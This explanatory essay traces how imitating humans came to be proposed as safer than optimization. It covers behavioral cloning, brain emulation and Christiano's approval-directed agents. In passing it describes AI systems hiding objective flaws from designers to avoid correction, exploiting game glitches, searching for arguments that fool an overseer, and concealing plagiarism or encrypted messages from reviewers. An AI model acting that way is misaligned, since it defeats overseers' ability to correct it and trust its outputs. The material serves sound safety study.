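# How imitating humans came to be proposed as a safe alternative to optimization

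## Why maximization looked dangerous and what it means to imitate a person

In AI safety research, human imitation means building an AI system to act as a given person, or people in general, would act in its situation. It is an alternative to an older approach, in which designers write down a goal and the system searches for the actions that best achieve it. From about 2012, several writers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend) proposed imitation as the safer approach. They reasoned that people already avoid most of the drastic actions a goal might reward, so a system that acts like a person should avoid them too, without anyone having to list them.

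Robotics researchers had been training machines to reproduce the actions of human operators since around 1990, and by 2010 they had a good account of how such imitation fails. Alignment writers later took up the idea because they were afraid of systems that maximize an objective, a concern that had not motivated the robotics work.

### Maximizers and incomplete objectives

The usual model of a goal-directed agent is the expected-utility maximizer. *Expected Utility Maximization*, an article on the website utilitarianism.net, breaks the procedure into three steps. The agent assigns a probability to each possible outcome of each action. It assigns each outcome a number, the outcome's utility, for how desirable that outcome is. Then it takes the action with the highest expected utility:

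EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

A maximizer is any agent that picks whichever available action scores highest on its objective, however unusual that action is.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, gave a short example of the danger. Her abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* reproduced in November 2015, describes a maximizer with the task of winning money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an ordinary trading plan has a 60% chance of earning $10 million and a 40% chance of losing $5 million, for an expected profit of $4 million. A second plan is to bet on falling prices and then sell fast enough to start a panic. This plan has a 50% chance of causing the panic and earning $100 million, and a 50%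 chance of failing and losing $20 million, for an expected profit of $40 million. The maximizer takes the second plan because it compares only expected profits, which don't include the savings other people lose.

Designers who think of the crash in advance can repair this objective by subtracting $1 billion for each crash, which lowers the second plan's score to minus $460 million. But they would also have to think of everything else that people care about and a trading system could affect, before the system finds something they missed.

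The gap is likely to do more than make results slightly worse. Russell (2014) observed in *Of myths and moonshine* that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in play, a system that optimizes it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". *Edge instantiation*, an article on the same tendency, gives the example of a system that maximizes the number of smiling faces. The objective doesn't fix the size of a face, and smaller faces leave room for more of them, so the best-scoring solution makes each one as tiny as possible. A solution drawn at random from everything that counts as a smile would probably look more normal, because the extreme result comes from searching for the highest score.

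Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), applied the worry to machine learning. They imagined asking a system for plans to cure Parkinson's disease and receiving a plan for robotic laboratories that run experiments efficiently but damage the biosphere. They also pointed out that greater ability can make the problem worse. A game-playing system rewarded for its score will switch to exploiting glitches once it is good enough to find them. A system that understands its designers has an incentive to hide a flaw in its objective, because if they found the flaw they would change the objective, and the current one would probably not be achieved.

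The evidence for this was thin. The writers had an argument about how optimization works, some thought experiments, and a few weak game-playing programs that exploited glitches. The argument also holds only when the neglected variable trades off against the objective and the system searches widely enough to find that tradeoff, which is not always the case. A weak trading program with a profit objective, for example, doesn't search beyond ordinary trades. The writers worried that better AI would meet the second condition, and that nobody had a method for writing a complete objective.

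### Two claims in one phrase

Imitation offered a way around the missing list. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the explanatory website Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and does that. Its main advantage for safety, he wrote, is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It will not carry out an elaborate plan to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. People found the approach attractive for this reason, though Christiano went on to argue that it has a serious flaw.

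A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. A person has a policy, although nobody can write it down and an observer can only watch what the person does. A base distribution gives the probability that a trusted source, usually a human or a model of humans, would take each action. For example, a human stock trader's base distribution gives nearly all its probability to ordinary trades and almost none to starting a panic.

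The appeal of imitation then contains two claims:

- **The safety claim.** The copy avoids catastrophic acts, because the person would avoid them.
- **The capability claim.** The copy is roughly as good at the task as the person.

A perfect copy of a well-meaning, competent person is both safe and useful, but an imperfect copy can be one without the other. A program that answers every request with a blank page won't cause a market panic, but it is useless. A profit maximizer may earn far more than any human trader and still be unsafe. Any imitation scheme therefore needs separate evidence that it is safe and that it is useful.

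The capability claim drew doubts early. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues seriously considered the goal of having a system "do what a trusted human would have done", given time to think, but they were unsure whether imitation could handle hard tasks, such as designing a new type of jet engine. To predict an engineer's next step, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to build than a system trained to do engineering directly.

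### Measuring how close a copy is

Since real copies are imperfect, a designer needs a measure of how far the copy's probabilities are from the person's. The standard one is the KL divergence (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler). For two distributions P and Q over the same actions,

KL(P, Q) = sum over actions of P(action) × ln( P(action) / Q(action) )

It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Each term carries the weight P(action), so the first distribution decides which disagreements matter, and swapping the two usually changes the answer. Take a situation with only two possible actions, A and B:

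| Person does B | Model does B | KL(human, model) | KL(model, human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 1% | 0% | infinite | 0.01 |
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 | infinite |

In the first row, the model almost never does something the person does half the time, and KL(human, model) is 1.61. It is only 0.64 for the opposite error in the second row, where the model does half the time what the person hardly ever does. In the last two rows, the penalty is infinite when the model never does B and the person does it once in a hundred times, but only 0.01 when the model does B once in a hundred times and the person never does it.

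This matters because ordinary training uses the lenient direction for added behavior. The usual way to fit a model to demonstrations is maximum likelihood: adjust the model until the recorded actions are as probable as possible under it. With many recordings, the average log-probability that the model gives to the person's actions approaches

− (entropy of the person's actions) − KL(human, model)

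The entropy term measures how varied the person's behavior is, and the model can't change it, so the only way to raise the likelihood is to lower KL(human, model). The recordings contain only what the person did, so an action the person never takes adds no term to the sum. Its probability in the model falls only because the probabilities must add up to one.

So maximum likelihood is better at ensuring that the model can do what the person does than at excluding what the person would never do. Still, if KL(human, model) is a small number d, the model can assign at most about d of its probability to actions the person would never take. For many tasks, a 1% chance of an odd action is tolerable. But if that action is an irreversible disaster, a 1% chance at each of 100 independent decisions gives a 63% chance that it happens at least once.

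Training in the other direction, to lower KL(model, human), would penalize those additions. But the model could then leave out much of what the person does and still score well. This training is also harder because the designer needs to know how likely the person would be to take each action the model produces, and recordings of the person don't contain those probabilities.

### Copying drivers and pilots

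The simplest form of imitation in robotics is called behavioral cloning. A designer records the situations an operator faces and the operator's actions, then trains a model to predict the actions from the situations. *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja* (Urbančič and Bratko, 1995) credits the term to the AI researcher Donald Michie.

Most histories start with ALVINN, a small neural network for steering a van at Carnegie Mellon University. *ALVINN* (1988) describes the first version, which learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, each labeled with the correct steering direction, rather than from a human driver. It then drove the van along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second. Pomerleau already foresaw a problem with using a human teacher, because the network would need examples of how to return to the middle of the road after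 a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

Pomerleau's follow-up paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), introduced a human teacher. The network learned while a person drove, with the camera image as input and the person's steering as the target. After about five minutes of this training, it could steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. The person's driving lacked examples of recovering from mistakes, so Pomerleau digitally shifted each camera image sideways to create 14 extra views in which the van seemed off-center, and calculated the steering that would bring it back.

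That repair works because the road's geometry determines the right correction. But a designer who wants to copy how someone runs a company has no formula for what that person would do after a blunder they have never made.

A flight-simulator experiment gives some evidence of how capable an imitator can be. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes how three people each flew a fixed route 30 times, producing about 90,000 recorded events. A learning program turned each pilot's records into a set of rules, called a clone, that could fly the plane. The clones flew very smoothly because the program had pruned away the pilots' lapses of attention and the corrections that followed, so a clone can evidently be steadier than the person it copies. The clones were also brittle, and could fail entirely in situations outside the range of the training flights.

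### How small copying errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) bounded this brittleness in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. In ordinary prediction problems, a model's outputs are assumed not to affect its next input, as when mislabeling one photograph doesn't change the next. But when a model drives a car, a steering error shifts the next camera image toward views that the human driver never recorded, because the human stayed in the lane.

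Suppose a task takes T decisions, and suppose the copy departs from the expert with probability ε in the situations that the *expert* meets. Let J be the total expected cost of a policy over the task, with each decision costing between 0 and 1. The theorem, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it, is

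J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

At each of the T steps, there is at most an ε chance that the copy first departs from the expert's behavior. After that, it may be somewhere the expert never went, where its training guarantees nothing, and it may incur the maximum loss at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying gives T × ε × T, or εT².

With an error rate of one in a thousand, a task of 100 decisions would ideally produce 0.1 mistakes on average, but the bound allows 10. At 1,000 decisions the ideal is one mistake and the bound allows 1,000, so it offers no protection. Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of the length. On many tasks it grows more slowly. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggests reading T as the length of time over which one mistake can propagate, which is short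 for a driver who can straighten out within seconds.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"). The learned policy drives, the teacher says at each moment what they would have done, and the designer adds those answers to the data and retrains. Bagnell reports that in a racing game, plain cloning failed three or four times per lap, and no amount of extra data fixed this. With the same number of examples from the teacher, DAgger quickly brought the failures close to zero.

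This result complicates the safety claim. Training can check that a copy "never does anything you wouldn't do" only in situations the person has been in, and a slightly wrong copy will get itself into others. DAgger fixes that by letting the copy make mistakes under supervision, which is fine in a racing game. But Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees for systems that could cause a catastrophe with a single mistake, and a method that has to make mistakes to learn is much less reassuring there.

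### The proposals in order

The alignment proposals differ mainly in what they copy and in how much optimization they allow on top of the copy.

- **2012:** formal definitions of a person's considered judgment, which draw on the idea of whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular brain.
- **2014:** approval-directed agents, which take the action they expect a human overseer to rate highest after reflection.
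- **2015 to 2017:** mimicry, which copies what a person does without having to copy how they think.
- **2015:** Taylor's quantilizers, which choose at random from the top-ranked fraction of a base distribution.
- **From 2016:** amplification and distillation, in which a person works with the help of AI copies and a new model learns to reproduce the result.
- **2019 to 2023:** the application of these ideas to language models, which first learn by predicting human writing.
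- **2023:** cognitive emulation, a proposal for AI that reasons in human-like steps that people can inspect.
- **2025:** Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction.

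## Copying the brain itself: whole brain emulation and formal definitions of a human's judgment

A behavioral clone learns what a person did but not what caused them to do it, so it fails in situations that the recordings don't cover. Whole brain emulation would copy the cause too. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) proposes scanning a particular brain in detail, then building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. An emulated pilot who drifted off course would recover as the real pilot would, even if nobody had recorded that pilot recovering.

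Their report grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford on whether emulation is feasible. The participants deliberately left out ethics and social consequences, so the argument that emulation would be safe came from elsewhere.

### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom separate two kinds of copy. Write x(t) for the state of a brain at time t and I for its inputs. One rule, f, moves the brain to its next state, and another, g, turns the state into behavior:

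x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  output(t) = g(x(t))

A program with rules F and G simulates the brain if it gives nearly the same outputs when started from a matching state and given the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F also matches f, apart from a relabeling of the states. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led a 2025 review of the field, makes the same distinction. He says language models are brain simulators "in a sense", whereas emulation means replicating the architecture that gave rise to the behavior.

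An emulation probably can't match the original brain exactly, because brains very likely contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow until two copies diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom aim instead for a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy behaves as the original might well have. That is enough for safety if the person would avoid a catastrophe in any likely version of events.

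### Scan, reconstruct, simulate

Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most plausible method was to chemically preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and image every slice with electron microscopes, which destroys the brain. The thinnest nerve fibers are about 50 nanometers wide, and the workshop's consensus was that each point in the scan should measure 5 by 5 by 50 nanometers.

Software then corrects distortions, traces each fiber from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the connections between neurons) and estimates how each part behaves. This last step is difficult because electron microscopes show shape but little about chemical state. Researchers mapped all 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but in 2008 they still lacked detailed measurements of the cells' electrical behavior.

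Finally, a computer updates the state of every part thousands of times per simulated second and connects the result to a simulated body and surroundings. The builders need to know how the parts affect each other, but not how the whole produces intelligence. They also don't have to write down the person's values, which made the idea attractive as an answer to incomplete objectives.

The whole plan depends on "scale separation", the assumption that below some level of detail the exact workings stop mattering. An emulator of an old computer can ignore the currents in the original's transistors because only the bits affect the result. If brains have no such level, Sandberg and Bostrom write, emulation is infeasible. Most workshop participants expected one of these three levels to be enough:

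| What the model includes | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | When $1 million buys the processing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, and their connections | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019 to 2042 |
| Also electrical states within each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2033 to 2068 |
| Also concentrations of chemicals | 10^25 | 1,000,000 | 2044 to 2087 |

The computing requirement in the second row is 10^15 neuron compartments multiplied by 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second. The early and late years reflect different assumptions about how fast computing gets cheaper. A billion-dollar project could make the second row's dates 11 to 19 years earlier, putting them between 2022 and 2049. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if this level of detail suffices, human emulation should be possible before mid-century.

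They also distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behavior and learning, from an individual one, which keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. A generic emulation could be very useful, but the safety claim is about a person whom others have reason to trust, so it requires an individual emulation that preserves that person's scruples. For an animal, they propose training it before the scan and checking whether the emulation retains the training. It is much harder to think of a test for scruples that would apply to situations the person has never faced.

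### The case for emulation first

Anna Salamon made the safety case for emulations in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. Salamon argued that emulations are a "relatively known quantity" compared with AI designed from scratch, and that they have human values. People could also prepare laws and safeguards for emulations in advance, because they already know roughly what humans are like.

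The argument also depends on speed. Suppose one country is four years ahead of its rivals, as Salamon said the United States was with the atomic bomb, and its emulated researchers run 1,000 times faster than biological ones. They would have 4,000 years of working time to design AI carefully before anyone caught up. Salamon didn't expect a world of emulations to last, because emulated researchers could build other kinds of AI faster than humans can, but saw emulation as a way to do that work more safely.

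In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered what would happen once people could copy emulations like any other file. An employer could save an emulated worker at a moment of peak concentration, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete it afterward. This might multiply productivity several times over, but it requires copies that accept deletion. Cheap copying would also push wages down until they barely covered the rent on the computers, so a lineage of copies with even a modest advantage could outbid the others for hardware. Shulman concluded that an unregulated market would favor "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

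Such groups could act very differently from the people they came from. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could soon replace its lost copies, so the loss would be no worse for it than the routine deletion of copies on a normal working day.

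This scenario could occur even if every emulation started as a perfect copy of a decent person. People's restraint developed in a world where nobody has a million replaceable duplicates, and a market that keeps the most productive copies is a kind of optimizer applied on top of the imitation.

Copying would also make some safeguards possible. A government could test one saved emulation exhaustively in staged situations, then use only fresh copies of it and reset them before their values drifted. Shulman suggests that rival states could staff joint inspection teams this way and enforce treaties that would otherwise fail for lack of trust. A permanent dictatorship could staff its police force the same way. Much would therefore depend on who the first emulations were, and Shulman recommends selecting and testing them carefully.

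### Partial brain science and the order of discoveries

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Superintelligence* (2014) and was less hopeful than Salamon. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, one of his doubts was whether emulations would inherit human values. Preserving values might take a more faithful copy than producing a useful worker does, so competitive developers could stop too early. Humans are also often not very nice. And although people understand how humans behave, they know much less about how a modified emulation would.

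Bostrom also worried that work on emulation might produce a different kind of AI. To emulate a brain, researchers have to learn a good deal about how its parts work. Before they can copy a whole person, they may know enough to build "neuromorphic" AI, which uses some of the brain's methods but isn't a copy of anybody. It could have much of a human's ability without any human values. Salamon had also seen that better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience speed up brain-like AI as well as emulation, and she was unsure which would gain more.

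Even if emulation came first, somebody would probably build more advanced AI later. Bostrom thought emulated people might handle that second transition better, since they would already be fast and numerous. The summary describes the overall effect as unclear, because emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition but adds a second transition.

Eckersley and Sandberg argued in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that the danger depends on the order in which the technologies arrive. They thought emulation would be safer if it came soon, while processors were slow, because its effects would be more gradual. This is in tension with Salamon's lead-time argument, which requires hardware fast enough to give careful researchers thousands of extra years. Fast hardware would give careless researchers the same extra years if they developed emulations first or stole them.

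Eckersley and Sandberg thought the safety of emulation depends largely on computer security. If owners can protect their computers, emulation is comparatively safe, and open research makes it safer. If attackers can easily steal computing time, emulation could destabilize world politics, and openness may make matters worse. They also thought, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because more emulations would exist at the start. That order might also ease Bostrom's worry, since it would leave less time in which people understood the brain's methods but couldn't yet copy a person.

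### Emulation in 2025 and 2026

Brain mapping has advanced a long way since the roadmap, though mapping a human brain is still far out of reach. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons. A mouse brain has about 70 million, 500 times as many. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping one would cost $200 million to $300 million for the images and $7 billion to $21 billion for people to check the software's tracing. Collecting the images would take about five years with 20 electron microscopes running in parallel.

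Simulations are larger than maps, but they copy less of any particular brain. In November 2025, a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The team built it from data on typical mouse cells and connections, so it doesn't reproduce any individual mouse and isn't an emulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition.

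A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo whose author used the AI model Claude for many of the rough calculations. The memo's earliest date for emulating a human brain is the mid-2040s. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goals of brain emulation.

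As with the roundworm, the hardest problem is learning what each cell does as well as where it connects, and money and hardware may not solve it. Zanichelli and colleagues, quoted in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, expect that recordings of what single cells do in human brains "will likely remain permanently out of reach". Without them, modelers would have to extrapolate from animals or use machine learning to fit the missing values so that the whole system behaves properly.

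The essay objects to that second method on safety grounds. Training can far more easily find parts that work than the parts this person has. A patched model might act just like the person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge, because it learns from experience in a way no human does. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, training on behavior pushes the outputs to match but leaves F free to differ from f. The more of the brain a team fills in this way, the more its emulation resembles an ordinary behavioral clone, with the same uncertainty about how it will behave in new situations.

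### A person inside the objective

Salamon's plan needs a working emulation. In April 2012 Paul Christiano proposed a use for a model of a person that nobody has to run. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, built on a term of Bostrom's: instead of stating what is good, designers state how to find out what is good, and leave the finding out to the AI. The definition has three steps:

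1. Collect a large amount of data about one person, and use it to pick out a mathematical model of that person, for example the simplest model that reproduces the data.
2. Imagine the model deliberating for as long as it likes, with a computer of practically unlimited power.
3. Let U be the utility function that the model settles on at the end.

The AI then takes the action with the highest expected U. Step 2 never has to happen, because the AI would act on its best estimate of what the person would conclude, and could improve that estimate as it learned more. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, an essay critical of the proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but infeasible to count. Mathematicians can still estimate that number very closely.

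Christiano claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal to be "not terrible", meaning that it doesn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without restrictions. Nobody had to list everything that people care about, because the imagined person would have unlimited time to think of it. But Christiano didn't think this solved the problem of controlling AI.

But every model of a brain has errors, as the critical essay points out, and here they could matter enormously. The data would cover a person's ordinary life, while the definition depends on what the model does over an immense stretch of solitary thought, and no recording could confirm that the model still resembles the person by then. Another problem arises if the imagined person tries to predict what the AI will do and takes that into account. The AI's choices would then influence its own goal,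 giving it a reason to act in whatever way leads the person to define an easy one. The designers could try to prevent this by having the person ignore the AI while deliberating, but that would be hard to guarantee over centuries of free inquiry.

### From defining the goal to choosing the action

The AI in this proposal is still a maximizer. Its objective uses the human model to score plans, and it searches without limit for the highest score. Suppose the model greatly overrates one of a million possible plans. An agent that searches all of them for the highest score will choose that plan. A system that instead does what the modeled person would do in its place doesn't run this search, so it chooses the bad plan only if the model also predicts that the person would be likely to choose it.

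Christiano's later proposals moved from judging worlds toward judging or producing actions. *Indirect decision theory* still defines the utility of a world as how good Christiano would judge it to be after idealized reflection, but it also considers an agent that maximizes a score for actions instead of worlds. Judging worlds means ranking entire futures, which is why the 2012 definition needs a person with such absurd resources. Judging the next action is a much smaller job, and a real person could do at least some of it. Mimicry goes further, since the human model only has to produce the action.

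The change limits what the AI can do. When a person's judgment only defines the goal, the AI can reach it by means the person would never have thought of. Once that judgment has to choose each action, the AI can use a brilliant plan only if the person, or the model of the person, can recognize it or come up with it.

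## Taking the action a person would rate highest: approval-directed agents

An approval-directed agent takes the action it expects a person, its overseer, to rate highest after reflection. Christiano proposed the design in December 2014, and Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes it most fully. The design replaces the unlimited deliberation in his 2012 definition with a few hours of thought about the agent's next action.

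### The procedure

The essay has two characters, a person called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. To choose an action, Arthur takes three steps:

1. List the actions available now.
2. For each one, estimate how Hugh would rate it, from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.
3. Take the action with the highest expected rating.

Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings, so Hugh doesn't have to rate each action. If Arthur had access to a system that answers questions in ordinary language, it could ask that system what Hugh would say. It would be harder if Arthur had to learn what "Hugh's approval" means from examples. Hugh would enter a rating now and then, and Arthur would learn to predict the ratings he would give to everything else. Christiano thought this was promising but wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high. He worried, among other things, that someone other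 than Hugh might enter ratings.

In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, written about a year later, Christiano explained why actions are easier to judge than outcomes. Suppose an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. An overseer judging the outcome has to find out where the diamond is, however long that takes, while one judging the choice only has to work out which box is the better bet given the AI's evidence. He therefore needs to know only as much as the AI does, which is fairly easy when the AI is weak but hard when it knows more than any person.

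### The weaker of the two sets the limit

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them. Suppose Arthur is playing chess and the best move is a winning sacrifice that Hugh would consider a blunder even after hours of study. Arthur won't play it. If Hugh would see the point of a move but Arthur can't predict this, Arthur won't play that move either. So Arthur's decisions can't be better than those of the less capable of the two.

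Hugh might still prefer this to playing the game himself, because the Hugh in step 2 can be much more capable than the real one. He can have assistants and powerful computers to help him, and he can spend hours on a decision that Arthur has to make in a second. He can also rate much smaller decisions, such as which line of play Arthur should explore next. If Arthur makes billions of these decisions each second and each reflects hours of imagined thought, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh.

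This depends on Arthur correctly predicting judgments that nobody ever makes. Christiano preferred to train Arthur by supervised learning, which means learning from examples with known answers, and somebody has to produce those answers. So in practice the reflection would last perhaps a week and involve real people and existing AI systems. Christiano considered it an open question whether such people would be well enough informed to judge the AI's options.

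Critics also thought it would be easier to teach an AI what people want than which decisions they approve of, since there is far more evidence about people's goals. Christiano replied in Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?* by imagining a person who works for an alien overseer. The person could watch the aliens, infer what they value, and help them get it. An approval-directed agent could do the same, but could also depart from the inferred goal whenever the overseer would object to the result. Another objection was that such an agent never makes better decisions than its overseer can judge. Christiano answered that the overseer could be a person working with another AI, and said this kind of bootstrapping was central to his optimism.

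### What approval was supposed to improve

Arthur has no fixed goal to protect from correction. It would help repair its own design, or accept a wiser overseer, if it expected Hugh to approve. If Hugh firmly tells Arthur to shut down, Arthur can predict that Hugh would rate disobedience badly, even if it believes it could do more good by staying on. *Abstract approval-direction* borrows a more gruesome case from the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI considers taking its user's brain apart to learn everything it can about what the user wants. Even a fairly weak predictor could tell that the user wouldn't approve.

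Christiano also expected approval-directed agents to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do careless work without trying to hide it, and somebody will probably notice.

Finally, the overseer and agent could grow more capable together. Hugh would start with a simple version of Arthur, then use its advice to oversee a better one.

### The bridge

One of Christiano's own examples shows that a small mistake in the ratings can matter a lot. Arthur comes to a bridge and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will collapse. Arthur also thinks Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. Suppose Hugh follows a natural-looking rule and gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else. The last row of the table shows an alternative rating for the detour, with an invented number:

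| Action and rating rule | Rating if the bridge is sound (99%) | Rating if it would collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Detour, under the 0-or-1 rule | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Detour, with a small penalty for caution | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Under the 0-or-1 rule, Arthur drives across because a needless detour is rated 0, the same as falling into the river. If Hugh instead rates the detour 0.995, it beats crossing, which has an expected rating of 0.99. On a scale where 1 is a safe crossing and 0 is a collapse, the detour wins whenever its rating falls short of 1 by less than the probability of collapse. Here the shortfall is 0.005 and the probability is 0.01.

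Another fix is for Hugh to ignore what only he knows and rate actions by how good they were given what Arthur knew. Arthur would then get a high rating for crossing only if it knew that the bridge was safe. Christiano thought Hugh should probably do both. But to do this well, Hugh has to understand what Arthur is thinking and why.

### A search for approval can find tricks

Arthur is still a maximizer, although it maximizes a rating. If Arthur could run a perfect simulation of Hugh on a description of every possible action, some descriptions would get ratings near 1 because they confused Hugh or persuaded him to approve. A wide enough search for the highest rating would find them, just as a search for smiling faces finds tiny ones.

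Christiano saw this problem in 2014 and proposed making Arthur approval-directed on the inside as well. Arthur would then carry out a calculation because Hugh would rate the calculation itself highly, rather than because it helps to find the highest-rated action, as might happen in the basic design. Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for arguments that fool him, so Arthur wouldn't run one and wouldn't find misleading actions that would get a high rating.

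Hugh's approval can't guide every step of Arthur's computation. To work out whether Hugh would approve of moving a number from one part of memory to another, Arthur has to move numbers around in memory. At some level Arthur must just follow instructions or rules of thumb that a programmer wrote or training produced. The reply also only moves the problem of Hugh's mistakes to a lower level, because he may misjudge a calculation as easily as an action. But it does replace one large decision with many small ones, each of which may be easier to check.

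*Abstract approval-direction* put the idea more formally. Let V(a) be the rating of the final action. Designers could have the system choose every internal step to raise V(a), or give each step i its own rating function, Vᵢ. Christiano preferred separate ratings where they were feasible. Standard neural network training can count as a crude version of this, because it computes how each part of the network should change to improve the final score. Christiano noted that if the version is too crude, the system may in effect go back to choosing every internal step to raise V(a).

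In the 2014 essay, he was also pessimistic about what he called black-box search, in which designers generate many agents, test how they behave, and keep the best. He gave three reasons why this probably couldn't produce an approval-directed agent. First, data on approval are scarce. Second, the designers don't control what happens inside the agent, and it may end up pursuing whatever measure they used in the search. Third, an agent that earns approval in the tests may not seek it elsewhere, just as humans don't reliably maximize the number of their descendants. This didn't trouble him much, because he thought AI developers were unlikely to use such a search for whole agents.

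Christiano later added a note to that part of the essay, apparently in 2016, saying he no longer agreed with its conclusions. He now thought that approval-directed agents could probably be built using black-box search or gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting them to score better. His priority was to make this work or find out exactly what prevented it. He promised further work but didn't answer the three reasons. His new position brought the proposal closer to how developers build AI, since they have a good deal of control over the training score but very little over the internal steps.

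### When the overseer can't tell

A person might misjudge an action even when the AI is much less intelligent than they are. Taylor and colleagues described a system trained on human novels that has to write an original one. It could copy an existing novel and reword it just enough to defeat a text search. A reader who compared the two books would see the plagiarism at once, but they would first have to find the source, which is harder than copying it.

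The informed oversight problem is how an overseer can learn enough about what an AI knows to rate its actions correctly. Arbital's *Informed oversight* calls it a "serious obstacle" to approval-directed agents. Suppose agent A produces y, whose true worth is U(y), and overseer B gives it a rating B(y). A has the right incentive if B(y) is as good an estimate of U(y) as A could make with everything A knows. B's rating can fall short of this even if B is smarter than A, because A may have had thoughts while producing y that B never had.

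Some cases are easy to fix. If A fills in part of a Sudoku grid, B may not be able to tell whether those numbers belong to a valid solution, but A can show B the full solution. Pictures of cats are harder, because A might hide an encrypted message in tiny color variations that look like random noise. A can't easily prove that a picture contains no hidden message, and it has no reason to reveal a message if there is one.

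Christiano suggested that A produce a report with each action. For the novel, the report could list the works it draws on. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that nobody knows what form such reports should take in general, since they would have to expose offenses that the designers hadn't thought of. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, considered adding a bonus for informative reports to the overseer's rating, but found that this fails when a good explanation would lower the rating. To use invented numbers, suppose a plagiarized novel gets a 9 if the reader doesn't know about the plagiarism and a 2 if the report names the source. A bonus of 3 for the honest report brings its total to 5, so A still scores higher by hiding the source.

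Saunders also tried making penalties larger when detection is unlikely, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. If a check catches plagiarism once in a hundred times and an uncaught copy earns a reward of 9, the penalty must exceed 891 to make the expected reward for copying negative. This could work for novels, but the chance of detection is practically zero for a well-encrypted message, so the penalty would have to be impractically large.

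*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies the same worry to AI agents that do safety research. Training pushes agents away from the mistakes reviewers catch, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. A reviewer who finds fewer mistakes therefore can't tell whether the agents made fewer or made ones that are harder to notice.

### Act-based agents

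In a later essay on Arbital, Christiano put approval-directed agents in a wider group that he called act-based agents. They all serve the user's short-term preferences about what the AI does next:

- An approval-directed agent takes the action the user would most approve of.
- An imitation learner takes the action the user would tell it to take.
- A narrow value learner takes the action the user would prefer, based on what it has learned about the user's immediate aims.

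Christiano argued that act-based agents tolerate errors well. Even a vague understanding of people is enough for an agent to guess that a user wouldn't kill himself, approve of being killed, or prefer it. With many slightly wrong models of the user, the agent would also still ask questions and avoid manipulation, so the user could correct it. However, these agents have only as much foresight as their users.

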